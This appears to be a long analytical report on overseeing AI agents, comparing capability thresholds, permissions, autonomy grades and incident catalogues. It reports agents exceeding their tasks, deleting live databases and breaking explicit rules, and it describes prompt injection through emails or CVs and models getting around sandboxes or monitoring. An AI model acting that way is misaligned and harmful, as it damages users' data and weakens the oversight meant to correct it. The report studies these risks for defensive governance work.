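Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is likewise built on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the April 2026 update added a set of Tracked Capability Levels and merged two areas of risk, misalignment and AI's ability to do machine-learning research. Combining them makes sense if the company, like Anthropic, is most worried about misaligned models that work on AI development,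 but the framework still starts from what the model can do.

Each company largely judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation that the leadership can approve or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. Anthropic must get an outside review if a model crosses the automated AI research threshold and the public version of the risk report omits important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers. The outside analysis of Google DeepMind's framework criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

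Judging capability is also getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It then revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July. So capability can be hard to establish even for the company that built the model, while effective access is hard for outsiders to establish.

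### One model, two names

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic makes it generally available. Users must pass vetting to get Mythos.

The safeguards depend on the subject of the request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when they flag a query in most Claude applications, the older Opus 4.8 answers if the subject is cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers if it is biology. For other work, the user gets the full model. In one test of agents' scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards took effect.

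The companies' frameworks use domain differently from the EU's high-risk test. Anthropic focuses on subjects in which the model could help someone do great damage, while the EU lists uses in which a system affects people's rights, safety or prospects. Cybersecurity gets some of Anthropic's strictest safeguards, but a system that serves only cybersecurity, even in a data centre, falls outside the EU's critical-infrastructure entry. The EU imposes heavy duties on hiring systems, while none of the three frameworks sets a threshold for hiring.

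For security work, who is asking matters as well, because a defender and a thief may make exactly the same request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to incidents. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on systems to find their weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, and each may have up to 75 approved users.
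- Specialized Access covers testing of critical systems, such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. The limit is 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

Much of this resembles ordinary access control. Anthropic tells customers with more than one tier to treat each "like any other privileged access" and give it only to the staff who need it. In the two higher tiers, organisations must run background checks and control outbound network traffic. The network controls limit what an agent can reach, but most of the other requirements limit who can use the model's abilities.

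Anthropic's most visible safeguards cover cyberattacks, which aren't among the four thresholds in its policy. The company still justifies these safeguards by the model's capabilities. When Anthropic first split the model in June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. Anthropic had set the safeguards cautiously, and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

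Sorting by permissions would group the same users very differently. A security firm that wants to practise break-ins on disposable machines may need Anthropic's approval, even though it can't damage anything real, while a software company can connect Fable to its live database without applying to anyone. If the company's coding agent deletes the wrong table, the cyber safeguards probably wouldn't flag it, because the command is routine database work. The verification programme prohibits the mass destruction of data, but that doesn't prevent accidental deletion.

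### What limits the agents from day to day

In the companies' agent products, users control many of the limits through settings such as Claude Code's access rules and sandbox. These settings don't depend on a capability threshold, so a deny rule blocks the same tool however capable the agent's model is.

The custom rules and checks on OpenAI's dots likewise apply to particular actions and accounts. For example, a user could let a dot read email but refuse to connect a bank account.

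Dots are agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. When OpenAI (2026) added dots to Astra's safety documentation in late September, it described them as built on existing model and agent capabilities. Dots therefore added little capability, but they greatly expanded the model's permissions, because subscribers could now connect a model at that level to their email and their money.

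### What thresholds catch and miss

The best argument for capability thresholds is that a capable enough model may obtain access that nobody gave it. A sandbox is software, so a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems may be able to find one in its own sandbox. OpenAI says it tracks cybersecurity partly because a model that could act autonomously for long periods and get around sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's defences against every other risk. Incidents during companies' own tests in 2026 made this concern much less theoretical. A list of authorised actions is a poor guide to what such a model can actually access.

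Limiting an agent's permissions also does little to stop a user who means harm. Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only good advice, which a chatbot can give without any tools. A thief running an agent will give it every permission it can use. In these cases the danger comes from the model's knowledge or skill, and the company that trained the model is best placed to limit it. That company can also test the model before release and add safeguards that then apply in thousands of products.

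Capability thresholds help much less with the ordinary coding agent. Deleting a database takes a single command that any competent model has been able to write for years. The damage would almost always fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and it wouldn't count as new, since a careless employee could have done the same in 2021. A weaker model might be more dangerous in this job if it misunderstood its instructions more often. Taking away the agent's production password would reduce this risk, but changing a capability threshold would not.

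The companies can fairly reply that they wrote these frameworks for catastrophes. OpenAI says its other safety measures address many less severe harms, and Anthropic points to its usage policy and other research. But under these frameworks, protecting the software company's database depends on product settings and the customer's own care, and Claude Code accepts an allow rule even if the user hasn't considered backups.

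A developer could link the two systems, for example by requiring a person's approval for destructive commands whenever an agent runs on a model above a certain threshold. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra during development were a step in that direction. Such a rule would make sense if the worry is that a model might break out of its limits. But it would protect databases poorly, because it would exempt weaker models that can delete them just as easily.

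## The argument for permissions and where it fails in theory

The argument for supervising agents by their permissions comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing shared computers. One was least privilege, the rule that programs and users get only the access they need. For example, an airline might let its reservation clerks book and cancel seats but not print the full passenger list. If the police ask for the list, the request has to go to a manager.

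Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". A clerk who can't print the list can't leak it, whether through dishonesty or carelessness, so the airline doesn't have to predict which it will face. This is attractive for language models, whose mistakes are hard to predict. Least privilege also makes investigations easier, because if customer records disappear, investigators only have to check the programs that could delete them.

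*The Law of Stop* (2026) explains why access matters more once a model can act. A chatbot that invents a fact misinforms its user, but an agent might act on that error and delete the wrong file. The article accepts that a chatbot's words can also do real harm, and mentions wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles worked best as warnings, and that a design that broke one deserved careful review. The claim that an agent with more access should always get more oversight goes further. It would be right if expected harm always rose with access, but simple arithmetic shows why it may not.

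### Expected harm, action by action

Suppose a company lists every action its agent may take. For each action, it estimates how many times a month the agent will attempt it, the chance that an attempt goes wrong and nobody catches the error in time, how much damage the error would do, and what share of that damage nobody could repair. Then:

Expected harm = the sum, over all permitted actions, of attempts × chance of an uncaught error × severity × share not recoverable

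In symbols, H = Σ nₐ × pₐ × sₐ × (1 − rₐ), where a is an action and rₐ is the recoverable share of the damage.

Permissions determine which actions are on the list. If the company removes the agent's permission to delete, the deletion term disappears, even if the company's other estimates were badly wrong. Autonomy mainly affects the chance of an uncaught error, because a person who approves each step will catch some mistakes. Reversibility determines what share of the damage someone can undo. Domain mostly affects severity, since the same wrong number does little harm in a restaurant review and a great deal in a drug dose. A more capable model also usually makes fewer errors.

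"Severity" combines several factors that a fuller analysis would separate. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents' awareness of risk, distinguishes an action's direct effect from the conditions around it, such as how many people or records it touches, how vulnerable those people are, and how many other systems depend on whatever the agent changed. Domain is only a rough guide to these conditions. Hospital patients are generally more vulnerable than shoppers, but far more depends on a retailer's payroll system than on the sign in a hospital car park.

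Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the US Federal Reserve, reach a similar formula in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* by adapting the one banks use for loan losses. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would lose and the amount outstanding. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how much the action can reach. They represent autonomy as the number of steps, T, that the agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step has a chance h of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With 12 steps and a 0.4% chance at each, that is about 5%.

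In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) offer another version, which multiplies the probability of failure by the value exposed, the agent's "action authority", and the number of later steps the failure affects before someone catches it. They present this as a conceptual model that has not been calibrated. Under this model, an organisation can cut expected harm without improving the AI model, by narrowing the agent's authority and adding points where people can see what it is doing. For example, a customer-service agent that only drafts refunds has less authority than one that issues them.

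But Darapaneni and colleagues define action authority as what a system may change without a human. The records summariser changes nothing, so on a literal reading its authority is zero, and its expected harm would also be zero however many doctors relied on it.

### When the read-only agent does more harm

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. A coding agent takes 10,000 actions a month on a company's live systems, and a medical summariser writes 10,000 summaries.

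| | Coding agent | Records summariser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts a month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that each causes an uncaught error | 1 in 100,000 (a wrong deletion) | 1 in 10,000 (a summary that leads to harmful treatment) |
| Expected errors a month | 0.1 | 1 |
| Severity of each error | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Share not recoverable | 80% | 100% |
| Expected harm a month | $40,000 | $200,000 |

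The summariser has five times the expected harm of the coding agent, although it can't change any files. A ranking by permissions alone would put the coding agent first.

Some published schemes rank agents roughly this way. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, gives an agent 1 point if it can only read, 2 if it can only write and 3 if it can do both. He then multiplies this by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how independently the agent acts. The coding agent would score 9, the maximum, while the summariser would score 3 at most. Huang describes a read-only fraud detector as "inherently lower risk despite high autonomy". He warns that read-only agents can leak or piece together private data, and he tells organisations to also consider how sensitive the data is and how important the systems are. But the risks he lists for read-only agents all concern information getting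 out, so they don't cover a doctor believing a wrong summary.

If doctors caught four out of five of the summariser's remaining errors, or if the coding agent made wrong deletions five times as often, the two agents would be equally harmful. Rates higher than these would reverse the result. The example shows that nobody can tell which agent is worse from their permissions alone. It can't show that medical summarisers are more dangerous than coding agents, because that result depends on invented numbers.

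Permissions are more useful for comparing two agents in the same field. If two coding agents work equally well on the same database and only one can delete it, that one is more dangerous. Permissions also help in deciding how to reduce risk. The company could remove the coding agent's whole $40,000 risk by taking away its power to delete. The hospital can't do the same with the summariser, because its only risky action is showing a summary, and without that there is no product. The hospital would have to make the summaries more accurate or help doctors check them.

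### What an average hides

Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show how large a single loss could be. In most months the coding agent would do no damage, but in about one month in ten it would delete something worth $500,000. A small company might not survive that, even if it could afford to lose $40,000 every month. The company might reasonably remove the agent's permission to delete just to limit the worst case, and it could decide this without knowing the probability of an error.

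Multiplying the average of each risk factor can also give the wrong expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions, 3% of which came under attack. During an attack, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rose from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share of the damage fell from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius grew two and a half times. Multiplying the factors' separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session. The true average was $1,775, because attacks worsened all three factors at once. The worst one in a thousand sessions lost at least $373,084. Nagaraj and Lee chose the settings for illustration, so the dollar amounts aren't estimates for real agents. But the mechanism is plausible, and a company could allow for it by estimating losses separately for attacked and ordinary sessions.

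Nagaraj and Lee think some harm has to be prevented because neither money nor later repair can undo it. In their model, detection and rollback can't bring irreversible harm within an acceptable limit at any budget. The proof assumes that reviewers can't intercept the irreversible action, which is a strong assumption because approval prompts are meant to let them do so. Their simulation relaxes this assumption, with reviewers blocking 90% of the harmful actions they look at. Even so, at a million sessions a year, review alone would leave about 660 irreversible catastrophes. If these results are even roughly true of real agents, some actions should not be permitted at all.

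Measuring everything in dollars is also a problem. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no defensible exchange rate converts an exposed customer record into money or a breach of the rules, and that fixing one hides a value judgement inside a constant. The same is true of the $200,000 for an injured patient. If a regulator doubled that figure, the same summariser would look twice as dangerous.

### How the main frameworks grade the four agents

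Most frameworks for grading agents combine permissions with something else, or grade autonomy separately. Feng and colleagues grade only autonomy, using five levels based on the user's role. They propose using these levels to issue autonomy certificates. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, along with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent acts at a given level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, its certificate would state the highest level at which it may operate with its current model, prompts, tools and environment. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

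To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest having it try a set of tasks alone, then again with more and more human help until it succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds alone is at level 5. The result could be misleading, because a reckless agent that never asks for help and often fails would be rated at a low level. A certificate might also not reflect what is at stake, so the records summariser and a program that summarises restaurant reviews could have identical certificates.

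*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme at the oil company ExxonMobil that grades each agent twice. An agent's capability level, from C1 to C5, limits how much autonomy it can have. Reviewers then choose its allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, based on the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who would be accountable. An A1 agent does single tasks on command, an A2 agent only advises, and an A3 agent acts under supervision. An A4 agent pursues a goal within fixed limits without approval for each step, and an A5 agent runs under general policies. If the risk is too high, the reviewers choose a lower level. If it is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

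The company applied the scheme to two agents. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It was capable enough for A4, but the company held it at A3 because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could have worked at A3, but the company allows it only to advise, because nobody can check its answers against an outside record and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Even as an adviser, the agent must work within fixed guardrails, and separate tools verify its reasoning.

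Here the company set each agent's permissions based on the severity of mistakes and the chance of correcting them. If other careful companies do the same, agents will often have the fewest permissions in the fields where errors are worst. Someone who then ranked agents across fields by permissions could mistake limited permissions, which resulted from good oversight, for a sign that little oversight was necessary.

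Safin and Balta grade autonomy and "agency", or what an agent can perceive and affect, on separate five-level scales. At level 1 of the agency scale, a model works only with the text it is given. At level 2 it can use safe internal tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources. At levels 4 and 5 it can make changes, and the two levels differ in reversibility, with level 4 covering changes that are easy to undo and level 5 those that are hard to undo.

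*Intelligent AI Delegation* sorts tasks by criticality, meaning how serious a failure would be, and by reversibility. It allows standing permissions for routine work but proposes "just-in-time" access for high-stakes tasks, which lasts only as long as the task and requires human approval where appropriate. The system can automatically hand a failed task to another agent if the task is reversible, but must stop or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible. The paper's examples of high-stakes domains are health care and critical infrastructure, so domain helps determine how much access an agent gets under this proposal too.

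Applied to the four agents, these definitions give roughly the following grades.

| Agent | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Allowed autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) | Agency (Safin and Balta) | Access (*Intelligent AI Delegation*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records summariser | Observer of the summary, but in charge of treatment | A2 | 3 | Just in time, for one patient's file |
| Coding agent | Approver, or observer if it never stops to ask | A4, or A3 under supervision | 5 | Just in time, with approval for deletions |
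| CV-ranking agent | Observer of the ranking, but in charge of hiring | A2 | 3 | Unclear: the list is easy to redo, but a lost job may not be |
| Refund agent | Approver | A3 | 5 for payments, 4 for drafts | Standing access below the limit, approval above it |

The two read-only agents are hard to place on a scale of autonomy. The summariser is fully autonomous if its task is defined as writing a summary, but barely autonomous if its task is defined as treating the patient. A company that wanted a low grade could choose the second definition. The agency scale avoids this problem, but it gives both agents a 3, and the restaurant-review summariser could get a 3 as well.

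### Permissions that are dangerous together

The expected-harm formula treats each action separately, but permissions can be much more dangerous in combination. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) credits the programmer Simon Willison with the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, read material from outsiders, and send information out. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. If the agent mistakes it for a genuine instruction, it sends the private data to the attacker.

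Better training reduces the number of successful attacks but can't guarantee that none will succeed, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026). A model processes the attacker's words through the same mechanism as its real instructions. Labels that mark who is speaking don't solve this, because they are also text that an attacker can copy.

The refund agent has all three parts of the trifecta because its job involves reading customers' orders, reading whatever customers write to it, and sending messages. The CV-ranking agent can't send anything out, but an applicant could still hide a line in a CV telling it to rank them first. Cutting the outward channel prevents leaks, but it doesn't stop applicants from manipulating the ranking.

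One remedy is to ban dangerous combinations of permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company that doesn't let an agent read the database if it can also send external email or make web requests. If the software that assigns permissions produces such a combination, a filter removes the email or web permission. This would be too strict for the refund agent, which has to answer customers. The retailer could instead use what Safin and Balta call tool fencing, where the tool rejects certain inputs. For instance, the email tool could reject any address except the one on the order.

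Repeating an action can also make it dangerous. One $90 refund may be harmless, but a thousand in one night may not be. For actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous", *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nested limits, from a sandbox around the program to caps on its requests and total spending. Tighter limits make the agent less useful, so someone has to find the tightest set that still lets it do the job.

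This is a reason not to treat permissions as a simple checklist, but it doesn't support classifying agents by domain. A regulator who knew only that an agent was used in retail would have no reason to suspect the trifecta. To find it, the regulator would have to look at what the agent could read and where it could send information.

### Access that nobody listed

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the difference between declared and effective access with a question: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has permission to open the file, and also whether O'Hara could change the file's permissions, change who is allowed to change them, and so on.

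Nagaraj and Lee compare an agent's unused permissions to a credit line that a customer hasn't drawn on. Banks count part of the unused credit as exposure, since customers may draw on it when they get into trouble. Likewise, an attacker may use a permission that has gone unused in an agent's account for months. A list of the tools the agent normally uses would not show this risk.

The reply is to base oversight on effective access and make that access easier to establish. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default and listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of allowed actions usually makes the system refuse something it should permit, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions can let something through unnoticed. They also wanted the system to check every access.

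*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* suggests that an agent's skills, the add-ons that let it do particular jobs, could declare the permissions they need, much as phone apps do. A summarising skill then couldn't send anything over the network unless the user had authorised it. This works only if other software enforces the declared permissions.

Even then, no one can easily be sure that the list is complete. Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement, because proving success requires anticipating every possible threat. An audit can find routes into a database, but it can't easily show that there are no others. A law based on effective access would therefore have to require a reasonable search rather than a complete list.

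### Permitted actions that are still wrong

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do the wrong thing. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) discusses an agent that is allowed to issue refunds up to a certain amount. An ordinary access system can check whether a refund is within the limit, but it doesn't check whether the refund needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or whether the company has suspended refunds for the season.

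AgentBound is a proposed system that adds a separate check after authorisation and before the action. It combines the agent's formal permissions, rules written by its owner, and the receiving website's description of what the action would do, including whether anyone can reverse it. The system applies the strictest of the three, so if the formal permissions rule out a refund, a manager's approval can't make it go through.

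This would catch only mistakes that the owner foresaw and wrote a rule about. Kaul and colleagues don't design it to defend against hidden instructions. The rules also depend heavily on the field. A retailer needs rules about consent and blackout periods, while a hospital needs rules about dangerous drug combinations. An organisation could start with permissions, but it would need its knowledge of the field to decide which permitted actions to stop.

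### Undoing depends on the setting

The same action can be easy to undo in one environment and impossible to undo in another. Zheng and colleagues count a change to stored code as reversible, but not a command to an industrial chemical process. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale for grading harm by agents that takes into account whether the environment offers an operation that restores the earlier state. Someone can undo a draft by discarding it, but can't recover a deleted file if the system keeps no old versions.

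Even experts classify similar actions differently. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists sending an external email among its irreversible tasks. Safin and Balta describe a public office where an agent emails incoming documents to the department responsible, and they treat those emails as reversible because the recipients can correct mistakes. Both classifications make sense, since a colleague can forward a misdirected file, but disclosing it to an outsider can't be undone. A single rule for all emails would therefore misclassify one of these cases.

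An assessor should therefore grade the action together with the system it acts on. This takes more work than reading a list of tools, but the company can then reduce the risk by adding backups or holding changes as drafts. A backup alone may not be enough. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the recoverable share as the chance that someone detects the problem in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. In the worked example, the coding agent's 20% could mean that staff notice one wrong deletion in four before the backup expires and then restore 80% of those. If so, better monitoring might help this company more than a second backup.

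### Permissions that build up

An agent's access also tends to grow. An employee connects an agent to the calendar in March, the customer database in May and the payment system in July, each time for a sensible reason. Nobody removes the old connections, and by August the agent has a combination of permissions that no one would have approved at the start.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes making access temporary and checking it continually. If an agent behaved oddly, the system would immediately cancel its credentials and those of any agents it had delegated work to. An agent delegating part of a task could grant only the access needed for that part. This limit guards against a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its valid credentials. The paper also recommends writing permission rules as code, so that an organisation can check the combined effect of many small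 grants before deploying them.

Withdrawing access can itself cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that if an owner suddenly revokes someone's access to a file, the person may be using it at the time. Letting them finish could expose sensitive information, but stopping them at once could badly disrupt their work. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving a database might do more damage than letting it continue.

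Certificates would also have to keep up with these changes. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a new tool or environment can invalidate an agent's certificate, and the developer must then apply again, though minor updates could go through faster. This would suit a hospital that changes its software twice a year, but would work much less well for OpenAI's dots, since users can connect new apps at any time. A certifier could approve a large set of apps in advance, but would then be approving access that most users never need.

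## What catalogues of agent incidents can and cannot show

The earlier comparison of a coding agent with a medical summariser used invented error rates. Incident catalogues are the obvious place to look for real ones, and two published in late 2026 cover AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 199 incidents compiled for ROGUE-AI, a project that replays incidents in simulated settings. Neither catalogue can settle whether permissions or fields of use are the better guide to harm, because of which events they include and which details their sources omit.

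### Harm and weakness in the Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. To enter the Registry, an event needs a working link and a word-for-word quotation that establishes what happened. It must also involve something specific to agents, such as tool use, delegated authority or retrieval of outside documents. Each event or campaign gets one record, so an attack on one company counts as much as an attack on ten thousand people.

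The Registry separates realised harm to a real party from weaknesses that somebody only demonstrated. For example, researchers showed in 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Nobody documented a customer losing data this way, so the Registry classifies the record as demonstrated.

In all, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realised harm. Almost all of them came to light in one of two ways.

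| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 38% therefore depends mostly on how many researchers publish their findings. If they added 200 harmless demonstrations next year, the share would fall to 27%, even if agents did as much damage as before. One security research website supplies 75 of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' main analysis, and none of the 75 involves realised harm.

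### Why the autonomy figures don't show an effect

Those 336 records cover events in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Kumar and colleagues label each record by the most independence the system showed, regardless of what its maker advertised. An assistant acts while answering a user's request. An approval-gated system needs someone to confirm a consequential step. A semi-autonomous system takes several such steps alone within an assigned task, and a fully autonomous one keeps running and choosing its own actions without human intervention.

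Realised harm appears in 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated systems, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The mix of events also changes with the autonomy label, so these differences are weaker evidence than they look for watching autonomous agents more closely.

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
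| Records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| With realised harm | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |
| Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 52 (31%) | 33 (56%) |
| Share with realised harm after standardising, all 487 records | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

Only 7 of the 83 assistant records describe an attack in the wild or a spontaneous failure. The rest describe flaws that researchers found, and these rarely hurt anyone. For fully autonomous systems, more than half the records describe such attacks or failures, and these usually did hurt someone. The difference may arise because researchers prefer to test popular office assistants.

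Standardising removes this difference in the mix of events. Kumar and colleagues took the harm rate for each kind of event within each autonomy group, then calculated what the group's overall harm rate would be if it had the same mix of events as the whole catalogue. The steep rise disappeared, and semi-autonomous systems had the lowest rate. The calculation used all 487 records, but applying the same weights to the 336 gives a similar result, at about 35%, 41%, 33% and 43%.

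This doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless. Among the 336 records, the approval-gated group contains one attack in the wild and one failure without an attacker, and both caused actual harm. Adding one harmless attack would cut that group's standardised share from 41% to about 30%. Even with thousands of records, these percentages would describe reported events, not how often each kind of agent causes harm while running.

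### The missing access data

The Registry has a field for the tools each agent could use, but it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues also couldn't analyse agents' authority, the reversibility of their actions or the size of financial losses, because the sources contain too little information about them. For 390 records, the sources contain no information about how any safeguards performed.

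The Registry therefore can't test whether harm rises with permissions, either within a field or across fields. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it can. They built it mainly to help people who design safety tests find failures that their tests miss. (They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.)

Older and broader databases have the same problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository of AI incidents and controversies. The reports so rarely described approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions that the researchers could sort incidents only into low and high autonomy. An agent that shows its user a plan before starting and one that sends a summary afterwards both count as high, though only the first gives the user a chance to stop it.

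### What ROGUE-AI counted

Wang, Alam and colleagues looked for events, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an agent built on a language model used a tool to take an action that did harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They gathered 253 reports and compared each with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 and found that two conflicted with their sources. One of those two had a headline saying that an agent had deleted a finished television season, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

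After further exclusions, 199 incidents remained. In 72 of them, the agent caused harm in real-world use. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 came from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

The demonstrated attacks had little in common with the incidents in the wild. Prompt injection, an attack that relies on hidden instructions, accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 incidents in the wild. Sixty-two of the incidents in the wild had no attacker. A company that prepared only for the attacks researchers publish would have prepared for little of the harm in this catalogue.

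The most common cause of real-world incidents was a wrong target (23 incidents), where an agent acted on, for example, the live database instead of a test copy. Unchecked authority was second (21), where an agent took a high-impact step that would normally need a confirmation or limit if a person did it. In another 10 incidents the agent went beyond its task, and in 7 it broke an explicit rule. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 incidents, followed by data disclosure and breaches of containment, with 10 each.

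This fits the argument for permissions well. "Unchecked authority" means almost the same thing as excessive permissions, and narrower access or a required approval could plausibly have prevented many of these 44 incidents. The exact ranking is less certain, because AI models assigned the labels from summaries of the reports. When Wang, Alam and colleagues had a model label the 72 incidents again without seeing the earlier answers, it chose the same cause for only 55, so the gap between 23 and 21 is weak evidence for the ranking.

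The bigger problem is that ROGUE-AI includes only incidents that involved a harmful tool action. It can therefore show how agents do damage through their access, but not whether they do more damage than systems that only score or advise.

A catalogue's rules for including incidents also affect how often attackers appear to be involved. In ROGUE-AI, 86% of the incidents that caused harm in the wild had no attacker. In the Registry, 34 of the 81 cases (42%) in which a generative system acted and caused actual harm were failures without an attacker. The gap is probably partly because ROGUE-AI excludes agents that did what a malicious owner wanted.

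### Few matches with the EU's list

The 199 incidents fall into ten settings. Coding agents account for 67, AI companies' evaluations for 30, and add-on tools and skills for 28. Enterprise agents and browser agents have 17 each, personal assistants 15, payments and trading 10, systems of several agents 8, customer-facing agents 5, and cloud operations 2.

None of these groups is one of the eight areas in Annex III of the EU AI Act. Cloud operations are closest to critical infrastructure. Payments are closest to essential services, which include credit, but an agent that sends cryptocurrency to the wrong person isn't deciding who gets credit. Of the four test agents, the coding agent would fit the largest group, while the CV-ranking agent and the records summariser would not clearly fit any.

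The catalogue's settings describe types of product rather than fields of use, so they do not show that the EU is regulating the wrong systems. An "enterprise agent" might work in human resources, and a browser agent might fill in a benefits claim, but the catalogue has no label for either use.

### Harms that the rules leave out

Suppose the CV-ranking agent places women lower than equally qualified men for a year, and hundreds of them miss out on interviews. ROGUE-AI would probably not include this, because the agent only returned a list. The Registry excludes audits of bias in a model's output, as well as eligibility and ranking systems that aren't generative. A ranking agent built on a language model might qualify, but someone would first have to discover the pattern and publish it. The pattern is harder to notice than a missing database, which a company discovers within minutes, because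 a rejected applicant never sees the other applications.

The Registry therefore omits, largely by design, the harms that much domain-based law is meant to prevent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't support claims about automated discrimination in general.

Broader databases do contain such harms. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds new labels to events from the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a version of the tracker with 1,498 incidents, of which 243 involve discrimination or toxicity and 314 involve failures and limitations of AI systems. The first group includes abusive chatbots as well as unfair decisions, so 243 isn't a count of people wrongly refused jobs or loans. Still, a catalogue that admits only agents that act could leave out many of the incidents in that group.

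Even the Registry, which is built around agents' actions, contains some harm from advice. In 36 of its 487 records, the AI system produced an output and a person acted on it. Realised harm followed in 31 of these (86%), compared with 124 of the 380 records (33%) in which the agent itself acted. These rates don't show that advice is more dangerous than action, since researchers probably have little reason to stage a demonstration of someone believing a wrong answer. But the 31 cases are about a sixth of all the Registry's cases of realised harm, and a scheme based only on what agents can change would have given those systems little attention.

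The 695 incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied show a similar pattern. They define agents broadly enough to include chatbots, and 453 of their incidents are low-autonomy, meaning that a person took part at each step. Some of these ended in a user's death. In 42 incidents, the people affected couldn't undo the harm or get it put right, and 22 of those were low-autonomy. But 54 of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no time to stop it were high-autonomy. So autonomy may affect people's ability to intervene more than their ability to repair the damage. These counts aren't rates either, and the high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent, so some of the contrast may reflect differences between older and newer systems.

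News coverage can also distort incident counts. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts incidents into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage rises for some, falls for others and fluctuates for the rest. ROGUE-AI's count of eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. There may now be more agents, they may take more risks, or journalists and programmers may report incidents more readily.

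### Looking for a catalogue with both

A fair test would need a catalogue that records both the field of use and the agent's access. None of the main candidates does.

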